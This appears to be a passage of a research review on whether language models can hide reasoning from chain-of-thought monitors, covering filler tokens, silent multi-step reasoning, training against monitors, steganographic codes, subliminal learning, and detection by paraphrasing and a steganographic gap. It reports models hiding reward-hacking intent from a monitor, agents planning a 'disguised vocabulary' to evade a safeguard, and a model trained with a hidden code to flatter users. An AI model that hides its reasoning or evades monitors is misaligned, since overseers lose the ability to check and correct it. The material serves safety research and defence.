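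The model does all of this in parallel. A token can use what the model computed at earlier tokens, but only in a higher layer than the one that produced it, so a chain of dependent steps can't be longer than the number of layers. Writing the steps out in words avoids this limit because the model processes each new word from the bottom layer up. Dots therefore allow more parallel computation but not a longer chain of steps, and Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with any reasonable number of them still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. By the same argument, no number of dots would let a model follow the shell game indefinitely.

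The ability was also hard to teach. The tiny model learned to use the dots only when its training included worked solutions that divided the problem into independent parts. Training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which each step builds on the last, didn't work. The commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had not improved with filler on common tests of question answering and mathematics.

Newer models do gain from filler tokens. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), fifty filler tokens raised the open model DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1 to 24.1 percent on a task that required recalling two facts and adding them, and Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. On a task about the positions of letters, DeepSeek V3 improved from 61 to 70 percent. The filler helped only when it came after the question. This fits the explanation that the model works on the question while processing the filler,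 because a model reads from left to right and can't start on a question it hasn't reached.

Any text can serve as filler, so honest advice about tomatoes could let a model do the same extra computation as a row of dots. Paraphrasing the advice would not disrupt that computation.

### What GPT-6 Astra can do without writing

Silent reasoning of this kind has been too shallow to worry about in most models, but that changed in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

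*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Such figures are called time horizons. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a person, fit a curve to the model's success rate and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applied this method to a wider range of tasks from 37 benchmarks, but Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them. It failed so few long tasks that the curve for tasks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with almost no upper limit on the estimate.

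To get a usable number, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This cut the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that the data didn't justify the assumption, since Astra might well solve half of all tasks lasting two to four hours. The commenter preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes, which seems safer. Even 8 minutes would be a large jump from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, and the same researchers had earlier forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

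Astra's abilities are also too uneven for a single horizon to describe. It followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly and scored 92 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles on which GPT-5.5 got 28 percent. Yet it solved only 31 percent of the sudokus and 15 percent of the KenKens, a similar number puzzle. Although Astra was much better than GPT-5.5 at working silently, it was hardly any better at hiding things in text. Its scores were within five points of GPT-5.5's on four benchmarks of steganographic skills, which included encoding and decoding messages.

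Filler also helped Astra on competition mathematics. When the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to the problems, its score rose 12.4 points from 77.1 percent. The gain was small or absent on most other tests, and Astra did clearly worse with short fillers on one numerical test about scheming.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Subramani measured something narrower, how many facts Astra can chain together before writing its first word. The questions were newly invented, so Astra can't have memorized the answers. One question has the model identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. In some versions, the model also has to work out that the city is Belgrade.

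| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, for the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, for the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on all 24 questions. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five linked facts when some are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Each question had only 20 to 50 samples, but the differences in the table are too large to be noise.

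Someone who knew the facts could answer these questions in less than two minutes, so a 40-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't mean that Astra can silently follow any train of thought that would take a person 40 minutes. Much of a competition problem may consist of recognizing a familiar pattern or checking many possibilities, which a model can do in parallel. A plan in which each step depends on the one before is more like Subramani's questions. Subramani guesses that a model might need at most three linked steps to deliberately underperform on a test in a crude way, but far more to escape its developer's control.

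### Loops

Part of the explanation may be Astra's design. In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with "recurrent depth" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends its activations through some of the same layers again before it writes the next token, so it can do more computation steps in a row without writing any text.

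Looping could also pass along more information. A written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits back to the model's first layer, while a loop can return thousands of numbers. Subramani hypothesizes that repeated passes give the model several chances to recall a fact, which might explain why Astra improved so much even if its total depth is less than twice that of GPT-4. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, treats the looped architecture as a rumor and questions whether loops would hide a chain of thought at all.

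The report alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, it was possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research company Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra's reasoning would be much harder to monitor, but warned that OpenAI could push the technique far enough to make monitoring useless. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

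In its own evaluations, OpenAI had already found "a substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can work from the model's chain of thought. The Stack quotes this phrase from the model's documentation in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Avoiding loops alone would not stop the trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes of architecture also help. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lowering it is the main aim of the first stage of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of the same relationship from several sources. Developers who improve a model's text prediction should therefore expect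 it to reason better without writing.

If Schulz and colleagues are right that models fail at hidden text because they can't read, compute, encode and write in one forward pass, models that can do more in each pass might eventually learn it more easily. Their experiments didn't include Astra. Testing it would require longer puzzles than theirs, because a model that can silently follow ten steps doesn't need to read back what it wrote.

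## Would ordinary training teach a model to hide its reasoning?

In the experiments on hidden reasoning, researchers asked models to hide their reasoning or rewarded them for doing so. Commercial developers normally do neither, and instead reward models for correct answers, working code and replies that people like. A model could still learn to hide its reasoning if doing so happened to raise its reward.

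### How a reward could favor a code

An early version of this argument appeared in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. It relies on the fact that people can express the same idea in many ways, such as "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack". The post calls this freedom the "null space" of language, after the mathematical term for changes to an input that don't affect the output. The argument also relies on optimization pressure, meaning that training strengthens whatever text leads to a high score, whether or not a person could tell why the text helped.

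Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in several steps and sees a hint only at the first one. At the start of training, its choice between "also" and "too" has nothing to do with the hint. By chance, in some attempts the model writes "also" when the hint points to yes, and the later steps answer yes after reading "also". Those attempts earn more reward, so training strengthens both tendencies. After enough rounds, the choice of word reliably passes the hint to the later steps, even though nobody designed the code and the model didn't need to plan to deceive anyone.

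The reward in this example favors useful text, whether or not its plain meaning is what makes it useful. But writing plainly is usually the easiest way to make text useful. One commenter on the post asked why a model that knows a relevant fact wouldn't just write it down. In the example, the model would write "the hint points to yes" unless something discouraged it. A penalty on reasoning that a monitor flags does exactly that, which is why the argument worries people most when developers train against what they read in a chain of thought.

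Developers often also penalize a model for moving too far from the one they started with. This penalty is based on relative entropy, the measure Cachin used, and compares the trained model's next-token distribution with the original's. The post suggested that a code in the null space would escape this penalty, but a commenter objected that it would not. If the original model uses two phrases equally often, a trained model that always picks one of them has moved away from it, even if people consider the phrases equivalent.

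The commenter was right. If a trained model passes on one bit by choosing between two phrases that were equally likely under the original model, it adds one bit of relative entropy. Where the original model writes "France" 99 percent of the time, passing on one bit adds about 3.3 bits, because half the time the trained model has to write something the original almost never would. The penalty therefore favours putting a code where the next word is least predictable, as the post's author replied.

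Whether the penalty prevents a code altogether depends on its weight. In the coin experiment, Skaf and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, at which each hidden bit reduces the reward by roughly 0.0007, while a correct answer adds 1. In another experiment, they started with a weight of 0.2, at which the penalty for eight hidden bits would slightly exceed the maximum reward for an answer.

The commenter also argued that the penalty may favor openness. A language model's grammar is more predictable than its subject matter, so changing a text's content may incur a smaller penalty than changing its phrasing. Useful information would then tend to appear where a reader can see it. The post's author replied that demonstrations or experiments would answer such questions much more clearly.

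### An image translator that hid its data

A well-known precedent involves pictures. CycleGAN is a system that learns to turn pictures of one kind into pictures of another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and a second, G, turned maps into photographs. Training pushed them towards two goals. Their output had to look real to further networks that tried to spot generated pictures, and a photograph x had to survive the trip to a map and back, which meant keeping

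||G(F(x)) − x||

as small as possible.

The two goals conflict because a map leaves out most of what a photograph contains. Photographs with different roof colors or trees can all correspond to the same map, so nobody could restore those details from the visible map alone. CycleGAN restored them anyway, including a pattern of black dots on a white roof in one photograph. The map was plain gray there, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in exactly the same places as the original.

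When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the maps, they found fine variation in areas that looked blank. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstruction of the photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changed neighboring pixels together, did little damage. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the finest detail of the map and not in the roads and buildings that a person would notice.

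The second network, G, had learned to read this signal. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. They could also make G produce any photograph they chose by imperceptibly altering almost any map. The alteration needed became smaller during training, as F learned to write the signal and G became more sensitive to it.

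This is steganographic messaging, because F already had the photograph and passed its details to G inside a normal-looking map. The pressures were the same as in the argument about language models, and nobody had asked for a hidden signal. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the maps a fourth channel, beyond the three for color, so that the networks could pass the information openly, which would reduce the pressure to hide it.

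CycleGAN is good evidence that such a pair of goals favors hiding, but poor evidence that a language model would find a way to do it. Pixel values vary smoothly, so CycleGAN's training program could calculate how a tiny change to each pixel of the map would affect the reconstruction, and adjust both networks accordingly. Words don't vary smoothly, and reinforcement learning often gives a language model only a score for a whole attempt, so the model has to produce at least part of a code by chance before training can strengthen it.

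### When developers penalize thoughts

Reward hacking means earning a reward through a loophole, for example by getting a program past its tests without making it work. Reasoning models often write down their plans to do this, so developers are tempted to penalize those plans. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and lowered its reward when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the intention out of its chain of thought.

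As Skaf and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the remaining text contained a code. Skipping a test takes little planning, so a model can decide to do it in its activations and write about something else, or rationalize the choice. This is unfaithful reasoning or latent computation, and paraphrasing the text would not have exposed the plan.

Skaf and colleagues chose tasks that are harder to do without writing out the steps. In one, a model with three billion parameters did multiplication. The experimenters banned the asterisk, and the model wrote "times" instead. They then banned the common words for multiplying, and it switched to a typesetting command that prints a dot. They had another language model list about 70 alternatives and banned those too, but the trained model used a rare character that looks much like an asterisk and wasn't on the list. These substitutes all mean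 the same thing as the asterisk, so they got past the bans but would not have confused a person.

In the coin experiment, the substitutes were unrelated to the banned words. In different runs, the model settled on "R" and "L", "S" and "D", or "P" and "D". This is encoded reasoning rather than steganographic reasoning, because the text was still plainly about a coin.

A third experiment tested whether the habit would extend to words that training had never penalized. A model with seven billion parameters read stories and answered questions about what the characters knew or believed, such as where one of them would look for a letter opener. It lost reward each time it wrote certain characters' names in its chain of thought. Every 96 training steps, the experimenters tested it on stories with names that had not appeared in training.

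The model soon began to avoid the new names too. It used initials, nicknames such as "Addy", lowercase spellings, Chinese text, general nouns, and sometimes an invented name, "Raz". In an early version, the prompt asked for answers in lowercase, and the model avoided the penalty by writing the names that way. Its scores on the questions fell when it first dropped the names, then recovered as the substitutes became common. This suggests that it needed some way to refer to the characters.

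Skaf and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general encoding scheme. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learned to avoid writing names and used whatever substitutes were available. Most of the substitutes would be obvious to a reader. The experimenters planted false notes only in the coin experiment, so they have less evidence here that the model relied on the substitutes. This is again encoded reasoning at most.

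Their larger worry is that a harmless penalty could teach a model a habit that has harmful uses. For instance, a developer might penalize swearing in the chain of thought and end up with a model that also disguises its plans. The experiment with names shows a habit spreading from some names to others, which is a much smaller step than spreading from swearing to plans.

### Messages between models

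Two models that share a reward may have an incentive to pass on information they are supposed to withhold. Yohan Mathew and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Hidden in Plain Text* using a misspecified reward, one that rewards something its designers don't want. Models could score higher by communicating in ways an overseer would disapprove of. In one version of the experiment, the models' weights never changed. Instead, separate models read batches of scored examples and rewrote the communicating models' instructions. Hidden messages emerged because they improved the score, although nobody had requested them.

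The sender already had the information, so this is steganographic messaging, as with CycleGAN. It also shows that a code can develop through revised instructions, without training the models that use it. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some pairs of recent models can develop a covert channel through repeated interaction alone.

Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025), in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to get models to develop covert codes. The models' abilities remained rudimentary, both in how much they could hide and in how well they hid it. They improved markedly when given a description of an algorithm to follow, which suggests that inventing a good code was harder for them than using one.

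### Traits that nobody sent

A model's text can also carry information that it was never rewarded for including. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. An experimenter tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and has it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenter then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student has never seen the instruction about cats, but it may well name the cat when asked for its favorite animal.

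The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B chose the cat in 91.1 percent of its responses, compared with 3.1 percent for the original model and 2.9 percent for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference.

The numbers can pass on a preference for cats without containing a message about them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in small models, new lists made to match only how often the teacher used each number still transferred 40 to 92 percent of the preference. The instruction about cats apparently shifts the teacher's choice of numbers a little. A student with the same internal wiring acquires the liking for cats as it learns to reproduce that shift. This would explain why, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, the effect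 is most consistent when both models derive from the same original model.

The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt supplied the teacher's preference. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when this addition was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model.

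The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With a medium-sized LoRA addition, the student mentioned wolves in 95.7 percent of its responses under the same prompt. Under Qwen's usual prompt, the figure was 0.7 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for the model before fine-tuning.

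Subliminal learning shows that a text can pass on a trait even after a filter has removed every visible trace of it. Developers often train models on text written by other models, so a tendency could spread between related models without anyone finding it in the data. But subliminal learning doesn't involve the abilities that matter for hidden reasoning. The teacher has no message to encode, the student has no code to read, and neither works through a problem in the numbers. A liking for wolves is also far simpler than a method for hiding reasoning would be.

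### Drift or disguise?

A chain of thought can also become unreadable without any pressure to conceal it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post about chains of thought, argues that this is unlikely to be an efficient private language, since an efficient writer would have no reason to repeat a word. The commenter suggests that o3's style drifted gradually, as languages do, because nothing in its training rewarded it for continuing to write like a person.

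Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a more extreme case. The two are the same underlying model, and Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards. Before release, Anthropic had other models summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training and look for surprising behavior. In a few kinds of task, the model's reasoning had filled up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis.

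The worst examples came from a card puzzle. Near the end of training, in most attempts that required long reasoning, the model began in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible. In the extract Anthropic published, hyphens and arrows join card names into long chains, and rows of skulls appear where a plan fails. The extract also contains the German curse "verdammt" and ends with a long scream of frustration.

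This looks nothing like an attempt at disguise. The model names the cards, and someone who knows the puzzle can follow parts of the text, such as a note that a card cannot move because the available spaces are full. Any monitor would notice the text at once. The references to cards and moves suggest that the model was solving the puzzle in these notes. If so, they count as encoded reasoning to the extent that outsiders cannot read them.

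The model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it replied to a person or used a tool. This may be because developers train replies to be readable and commands have to be in the right format, while private notes have neither requirement. The change might seem suspicious, but Anthropic found no clear instances in these transcripts of deceptive actions unrelated to solving the task.

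Drift should appear wherever training doesn't reward readability, and the text should look odd to everyone. Disguise should instead depend on the monitor, becoming more common when the monitor penalizes certain content and looking more innocent as the monitor improves. The substitutions in Skaf and colleagues' experiments did depend on which words were banned, although they were too crude to look innocent. Anthropic doesn't describe any such dependence in the card puzzle.

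The same document mentions one attempt at disguise, which happened while the model was at work rather than in training. Several copies of Mythos 5 were solving mathematics problems on a computer where, by mistake, they shared files and other resources. They began to shut down one another's programs. Some of them wrongly concluded that a safeguard was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". They had not learned this particular trick from any reward. Anthropic observed the incident only once, and the agents had announced their plan in the same text they meant to disguise.

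### What stands in the way

The argument that training pressure could teach a model to hide its reasoning depends on training that penalizes visible thoughts. Many developers try to avoid such penalties because of results such as Baker and colleagues', but they don't always succeed. Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had exposed the chain of thought to training in a small fraction of Mythos 5's episodes, and that similar errors had affected some earlier models. Skaf and colleagues note that developers also have reasons to shape the reasoning on purpose, because users may see it and regulators may object to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has rewarded its models for coherent reasoning.

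Anthropic checked for damage by giving Mythos 5 mathematics and physics problems with a limited number of known solutions. When the model got the answer right, it mentioned a known solution in its reasoning about as often as other recent Claude models did. This is mildly reassuring, but the model had no reason to conceal anything in these problems.

Even with a penalty, a model may never discover a code. Skaf and colleagues had to help the model find one in the coin experiment. They first let it learn the task without any penalty, then introduced the banned words in stages. They encouraged varied output so that the model would try more alternatives. They also deducted two points, twice the reward for a correct answer, for answers of 30 tokens or fewer, because the model could otherwise have avoided the penalty for banned words by writing almost nothing.

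Despite all this, only one of the three final runs found a successful code within six hours. Two further tests suggest that the main obstacle was finding a code. The model learned faster and more reliably when the prompt told it to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. It also learned faster when the experimenters added ready-made solutions to its training, and faster still when they added more, up to a tenth of the examples.

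Swapping two words is about the simplest possible code. A code inside text on another subject would be much harder for a model to find by chance, and Schulz and colleagues found that most of their models struggled to reason in such text even after seeing thousands of correct examples. A model under training pressure also has easier options, such as using a synonym, leaving the subject out, or doing the work in its activations. Each of these is enough to get past many monitors, and once a model gets the full reward, training does little to change it further.

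Models also have limited control over their reasoning. Chen and colleagues measured this in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (March 2026) by giving models difficult questions and a simple instruction about how to reason, such as not to use a certain word. A model that can't keep a word out of its chain of thought when asked seems unlikely to be able to keep a plan out of it.

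This point was weaker by June. When the UK's AI Security Institute reran the test with an improved prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 followed the instruction 30 percent of the time, Mythos 5 64 percent, and Mythos Preview, a slightly older model, 78 percent. The improved prompt made a large difference for two of the three, so earlier tests probably understated what models can do. Anthropic saw something similar in a test where a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded at first, but with a better prompt it succeeded 9.2 percent of the time because it mentioned the side task less often.

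Other results still show weak control. Anthropic gave several models a secret password and told them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning. Another model then tried to extract it in 150 separate investigations of each model, and none of the models reliably kept it secret over long conversations. The test was harsher than the conditions of ordinary reasoning, because the investigating model could write the beginning of a tested model's reply and have that model finish it.

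All of these tests measure whether a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, but training can change what a model writes without any instructions. The small model that replaced "Heads" with "R" did so without being told to avoid the word. Models' poor results on these tests are therefore good evidence that today's models can't easily decide to hide their reasoning, but much weaker evidence about what long training against a monitor would produce.

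## How could hidden meaning in a model's text be detected or measured?

If long training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its reasoning, developers need a way to detect this. Most detectors for hidden messages compare a suspicious text with text known to be innocent. Some count features chosen by experts, and others are neural networks trained on texts with and without hidden messages. All of them resemble Cachin's warden, who knows how a prisoner writes when he has nothing to hide. For example, someone who suspects that holiday photographs contain hidden data can collect thousands of ordinary photographs for comparison.

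### Nothing innocent to compare with

Nobody has such a collection for a model's reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody can build one without first solving the problem the detector is meant to solve. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies widely with the model and its training. The closest match would be reasoning from the same model before its latest round of training. But that training can also change a model's style for reasons unrelated to hidden meaning, as the skulls and arrows in Mythos 5's card puzzle showed.

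Researchers often show a model's chain of thought to another language model and ask whether it looks suspicious or unreadable. Anwar and colleagues point out that this check can miss hidden messages and raise false alarms, since good stegotext looks normal and strange text may be harmless. GPT-5, for example, has used words such as "marinade" in its chain of thought for no clear reason, according to *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. Nobody can tell from the word alone whether it helped the model.

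Other methods examine what the model gains from the text rather than how the text looks. The oldest is to change the wording and test whether the model performs worse.

### Rewriting the reasoning

Paraphrasing can be used to test for hidden meaning as well as to defend against it. Experimenters let a model reason through a set of problems and record how many it gets right. They then have a second model paraphrase the reasoning, and the first model continues from the paraphrase to an answer. If the first model used only the plain meaning, which the paraphrase keeps, its score should hardly change. If the score falls, the model may have relied on something in the original wording.

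Suppose a model solves 90 percent of a set of long puzzles about whether a lamp is on, while writing only about tomatoes. A paraphraser then changes "Mulch keeps the roots cool" to "A layer of mulch stops the roots from getting hot", which removes any feature of the original wording that stood for "on". If the score drops to 50 percent, the model probably needed its hidden notes. If the score stays at 90 percent, the model either tracked the lamp's state in its activations or used a code that survived the paraphrasing, so a steady score is not evidence against latent computation or unfaithful reasoning.

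The timing of the paraphrasing also matters, because a model that has reached its answer through hidden steps may state it openly in its last sentence, and a good paraphraser applied only to the finished text will preserve that answer. Roger and Greenblatt suggest paraphrasing a long chain of thought at several points while the model is writing it, so that hidden information can't accumulate.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2023. According to Roger and Greenblatt, models solving math and logic problems were not sensitive to the exact phrasing of their reasoning, so they were unlikely to be hiding steps in it. This is decent evidence about 2023 models on those tasks, but it doesn't establish the same for later models trained with far more reinforcement learning.

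### A code made of opening sentences

The result left Roger and Greenblatt with no natural example of hidden reasoning to study, so they made one. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions with whichever answer the user would agree with. Each question came with a short biography that revealed the user's politics only indirectly. For example, a user born in 1950 might dislike the president elected when they were 22. The model had to work out that the year was 1972, that the winner was Richard Nixon, a Republican, and that the user was therefore probably liberal.

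The model couldn't reliably flatter the user when it answered at once. It could when it reasoned in plain words, but then anyone reading the reasoning would see what it was doing. To hide the reasoning, it used a code of 18 opening sentences, one for each presidential election from 1952 to 2020. For 1972, the model began its answer with "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand". It could then read the year from that sentence and choose the liberal or the conservative answer.

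Models trained on this code matched the user's views more often than models that answered directly, although two of the six training runs failed to produce a model that used the code accurately. Roger and Greenblatt also trained a model to begin with one of the 18 sentences chosen at random. It did no better than a model that answered directly, so the gain came from the information in the opening, not the extra words.

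As this report uses the term, this is a single step of steganographic reasoning, using a code that people designed and the model learned from 2,000 examples. The opening can carry at most 4.2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 18. The result falls far short of following a shell game through a page of gardening advice, but it showed that a bland sentence can help a model reach a better answer.

### How much survives a rewrite

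Roger and Greenblatt then measured how well paraphrasing removes hidden information. Models of the time were poor at hiding things, so the experimenters wrote programs that did the hiding with a model's help, on the assumption that these would outperform a model working unaided. A program hid a string of random bits in an answer, usually one by GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. If a message has n bits and comes back perfectly in a share f of cases, the estimated amount that gets through is

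C = n − f · log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) · log₂[(2ⁿ − 1) / (1 − f)]

For a 30-bit message that is recovered intact a tenth of the time, the formula gives about 2.5 bits. It treats all other messages as completely scrambled, so it underestimates the information carried by codes that deliver most of a message but rarely all of it. Two other estimation methods gave similar results.

The paraphraser removed hidden information more effectively when it also saw the user's question and was instructed to keep only what helped to answer it. In one of the hiding methods, the model began its answer by stating its age, a number from 0 to 63 that encoded six bits. A paraphraser told to preserve the meaning will keep the age, but one that has the question and the narrower instruction can leave it out.

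Under the right conditions, no hiding method got more than three bits through per kilobyte of text (about 170 English words) on average. At that rate, sending the five states of the lamp would take nearly 300 words, and a 128-bit key would take about 7,000. The limit doesn't protect against messages that need only one bit, such as a signal to begin something two models have already planned.

The defense requires a paraphraser too weak to read the code, or at least to preserve it, but good enough to paraphrase the answer without making it worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo met both requirements when GPT-4 was the writer, but they may conflict on harder material. If an answer relies on an acronym, for instance, a weak paraphraser may be unable to distinguish a real acronym that must stay from one invented to carry a message. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that developers could penalize answers that look suspiciously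 hard to paraphrase.

Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information can also be hidden in the choice of reasoning steps, and that ordinary paraphrasing tends to leave it intact.

### A lower score can be innocent

A model may do worse after a rewrite because the paraphraser damaged the reasoning. The paraphraser may drop a step that looked redundant or copy a digit wrongly, and one wrong digit can ruin a long calculation. Some wording also matters without carrying hidden meaning. If the model has called a quantity S and the paraphraser calls it "the total" in one place and "the result" in another, the model may not treat them as the same quantity. A model may also be worse at continuing reasoning in a style unlike its own.

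Experimenters can reduce these doubts by checking the rewrites for lost steps and by running the same paraphraser on the reasoning of a model with no known incentive to hide information. If paraphrasing lowers that model's score by two points and the suspected model's by twenty, the suspected model's wording deserves a closer look. The gap still wouldn't prove that the wording contained a code, because the suspected model's reasoning may just be terser and easier to damage.

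Anthropic has used paraphrasing to test for encoded reasoning. In early 2026, Anwar and colleagues described it as the only leading developer to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out such reasoning. The method, which Fabien Roger set out in 2025, starts with chains of thought from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Another model paraphrases them. The experimenters then fine-tune two copies of the first model as it was before that training, one on the original texts and the other on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the originals does better on the tasks, the original wording may have contained something useful that the paraphrases lost.

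Roger and Anwar's group both consider the results hard to interpret, whether or not they show a difference. The paraphrases may be worse training data for some ordinary reason, which would produce a difference even without a code. If there is a code, the results may still show no difference, because the code survived the paraphrasing or because the copy couldn't learn it from a limited number of examples.

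### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues' test compares how much the same text helps two readers, so the text does not need to be rewritten. One reader, called the receiver, can decode the text, and the other, called the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. When a model may be hiding its own reasoning, it serves as the receiver and reads back what it wrote.

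The experimenters choose a task and a way of scoring it, such as the share of correct answers. Let U be a reader's best expected score. The information that a reader can use in the text is the improvement it brings:

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' improvements, and dividing it by the receiver's improvement gives a normalized version:

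gap = I_receiver − I_sentinel

normalized gap = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

Take a lamp puzzle too long for either reader to solve in its activations, and let both read the tomato advice before answering.

| Reader | Correct without the text | Correct with the text | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The gap is 40 points, and the normalized gap is 1 − 5/45, or 0.89. The sentinel gained only about a ninth as much from the text as the receiver did. If the model had written plainly about the lamp, both readers would have gained 45 points and the gap would be zero. The normalized gap can't be calculated for a puzzle that the receiver solves just as well without the text.

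This test doesn't depend on whether the text looks normal, so it could in principle expose even a message hidden with a perfectly secure method. However, the auditor must be able to intercept the text, give it to both readers, and see what they would do with it without letting them do any damage. The message must also affect how the readers perform the chosen task. An arithmetic score, for example, would not reveal a hidden note about a password or an instruction that matters only next month.

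### What happened when they tried it

Today's models hide too little meaning in their text for a natural test, so Anwar and colleagues supplied the codes. In the simplest trial, Qwen2.5-14B reasoned through math, general knowledge and coin-flip problems. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while the sentinel saw a version in which each word had some chance of being encoded in ROT-13. As that chance rose from 0 to 100 percent, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. Because no model had learned a code, this result mostly confirms that the calculation works as expected.

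In another trial, which extended Skaf and colleagues' experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to track coin flips with codewords. One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A second could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails, and a third used no codewords.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
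| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

The second and third rows each involve two words unfamiliar to the sentinel, but their gaps are very different. A reader that knows half of a code can presumably guess much of the rest. Counting unfamiliar words would miss this difference, which is a reason to measure a sentinel's understanding directly.

The gap also shrank when the experimenters made the sentinel reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. It then inferred more often that "Sun" meant heads. Whether a text counts as steganographic may therefore depend on how long the monitor reasons. The experimenters also trained a paraphraser to make the gap small without changing the receiver's answers. It learned to rewrite the coded reasoning in a form the sentinel could follow, which nearly eliminated the gap. A paraphraser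 trained only to preserve correct answers did not have this effect. A paraphraser that translates the code would be more useful to a developer than one that merely destroys it, but training it required a receiver that could already decode the text.

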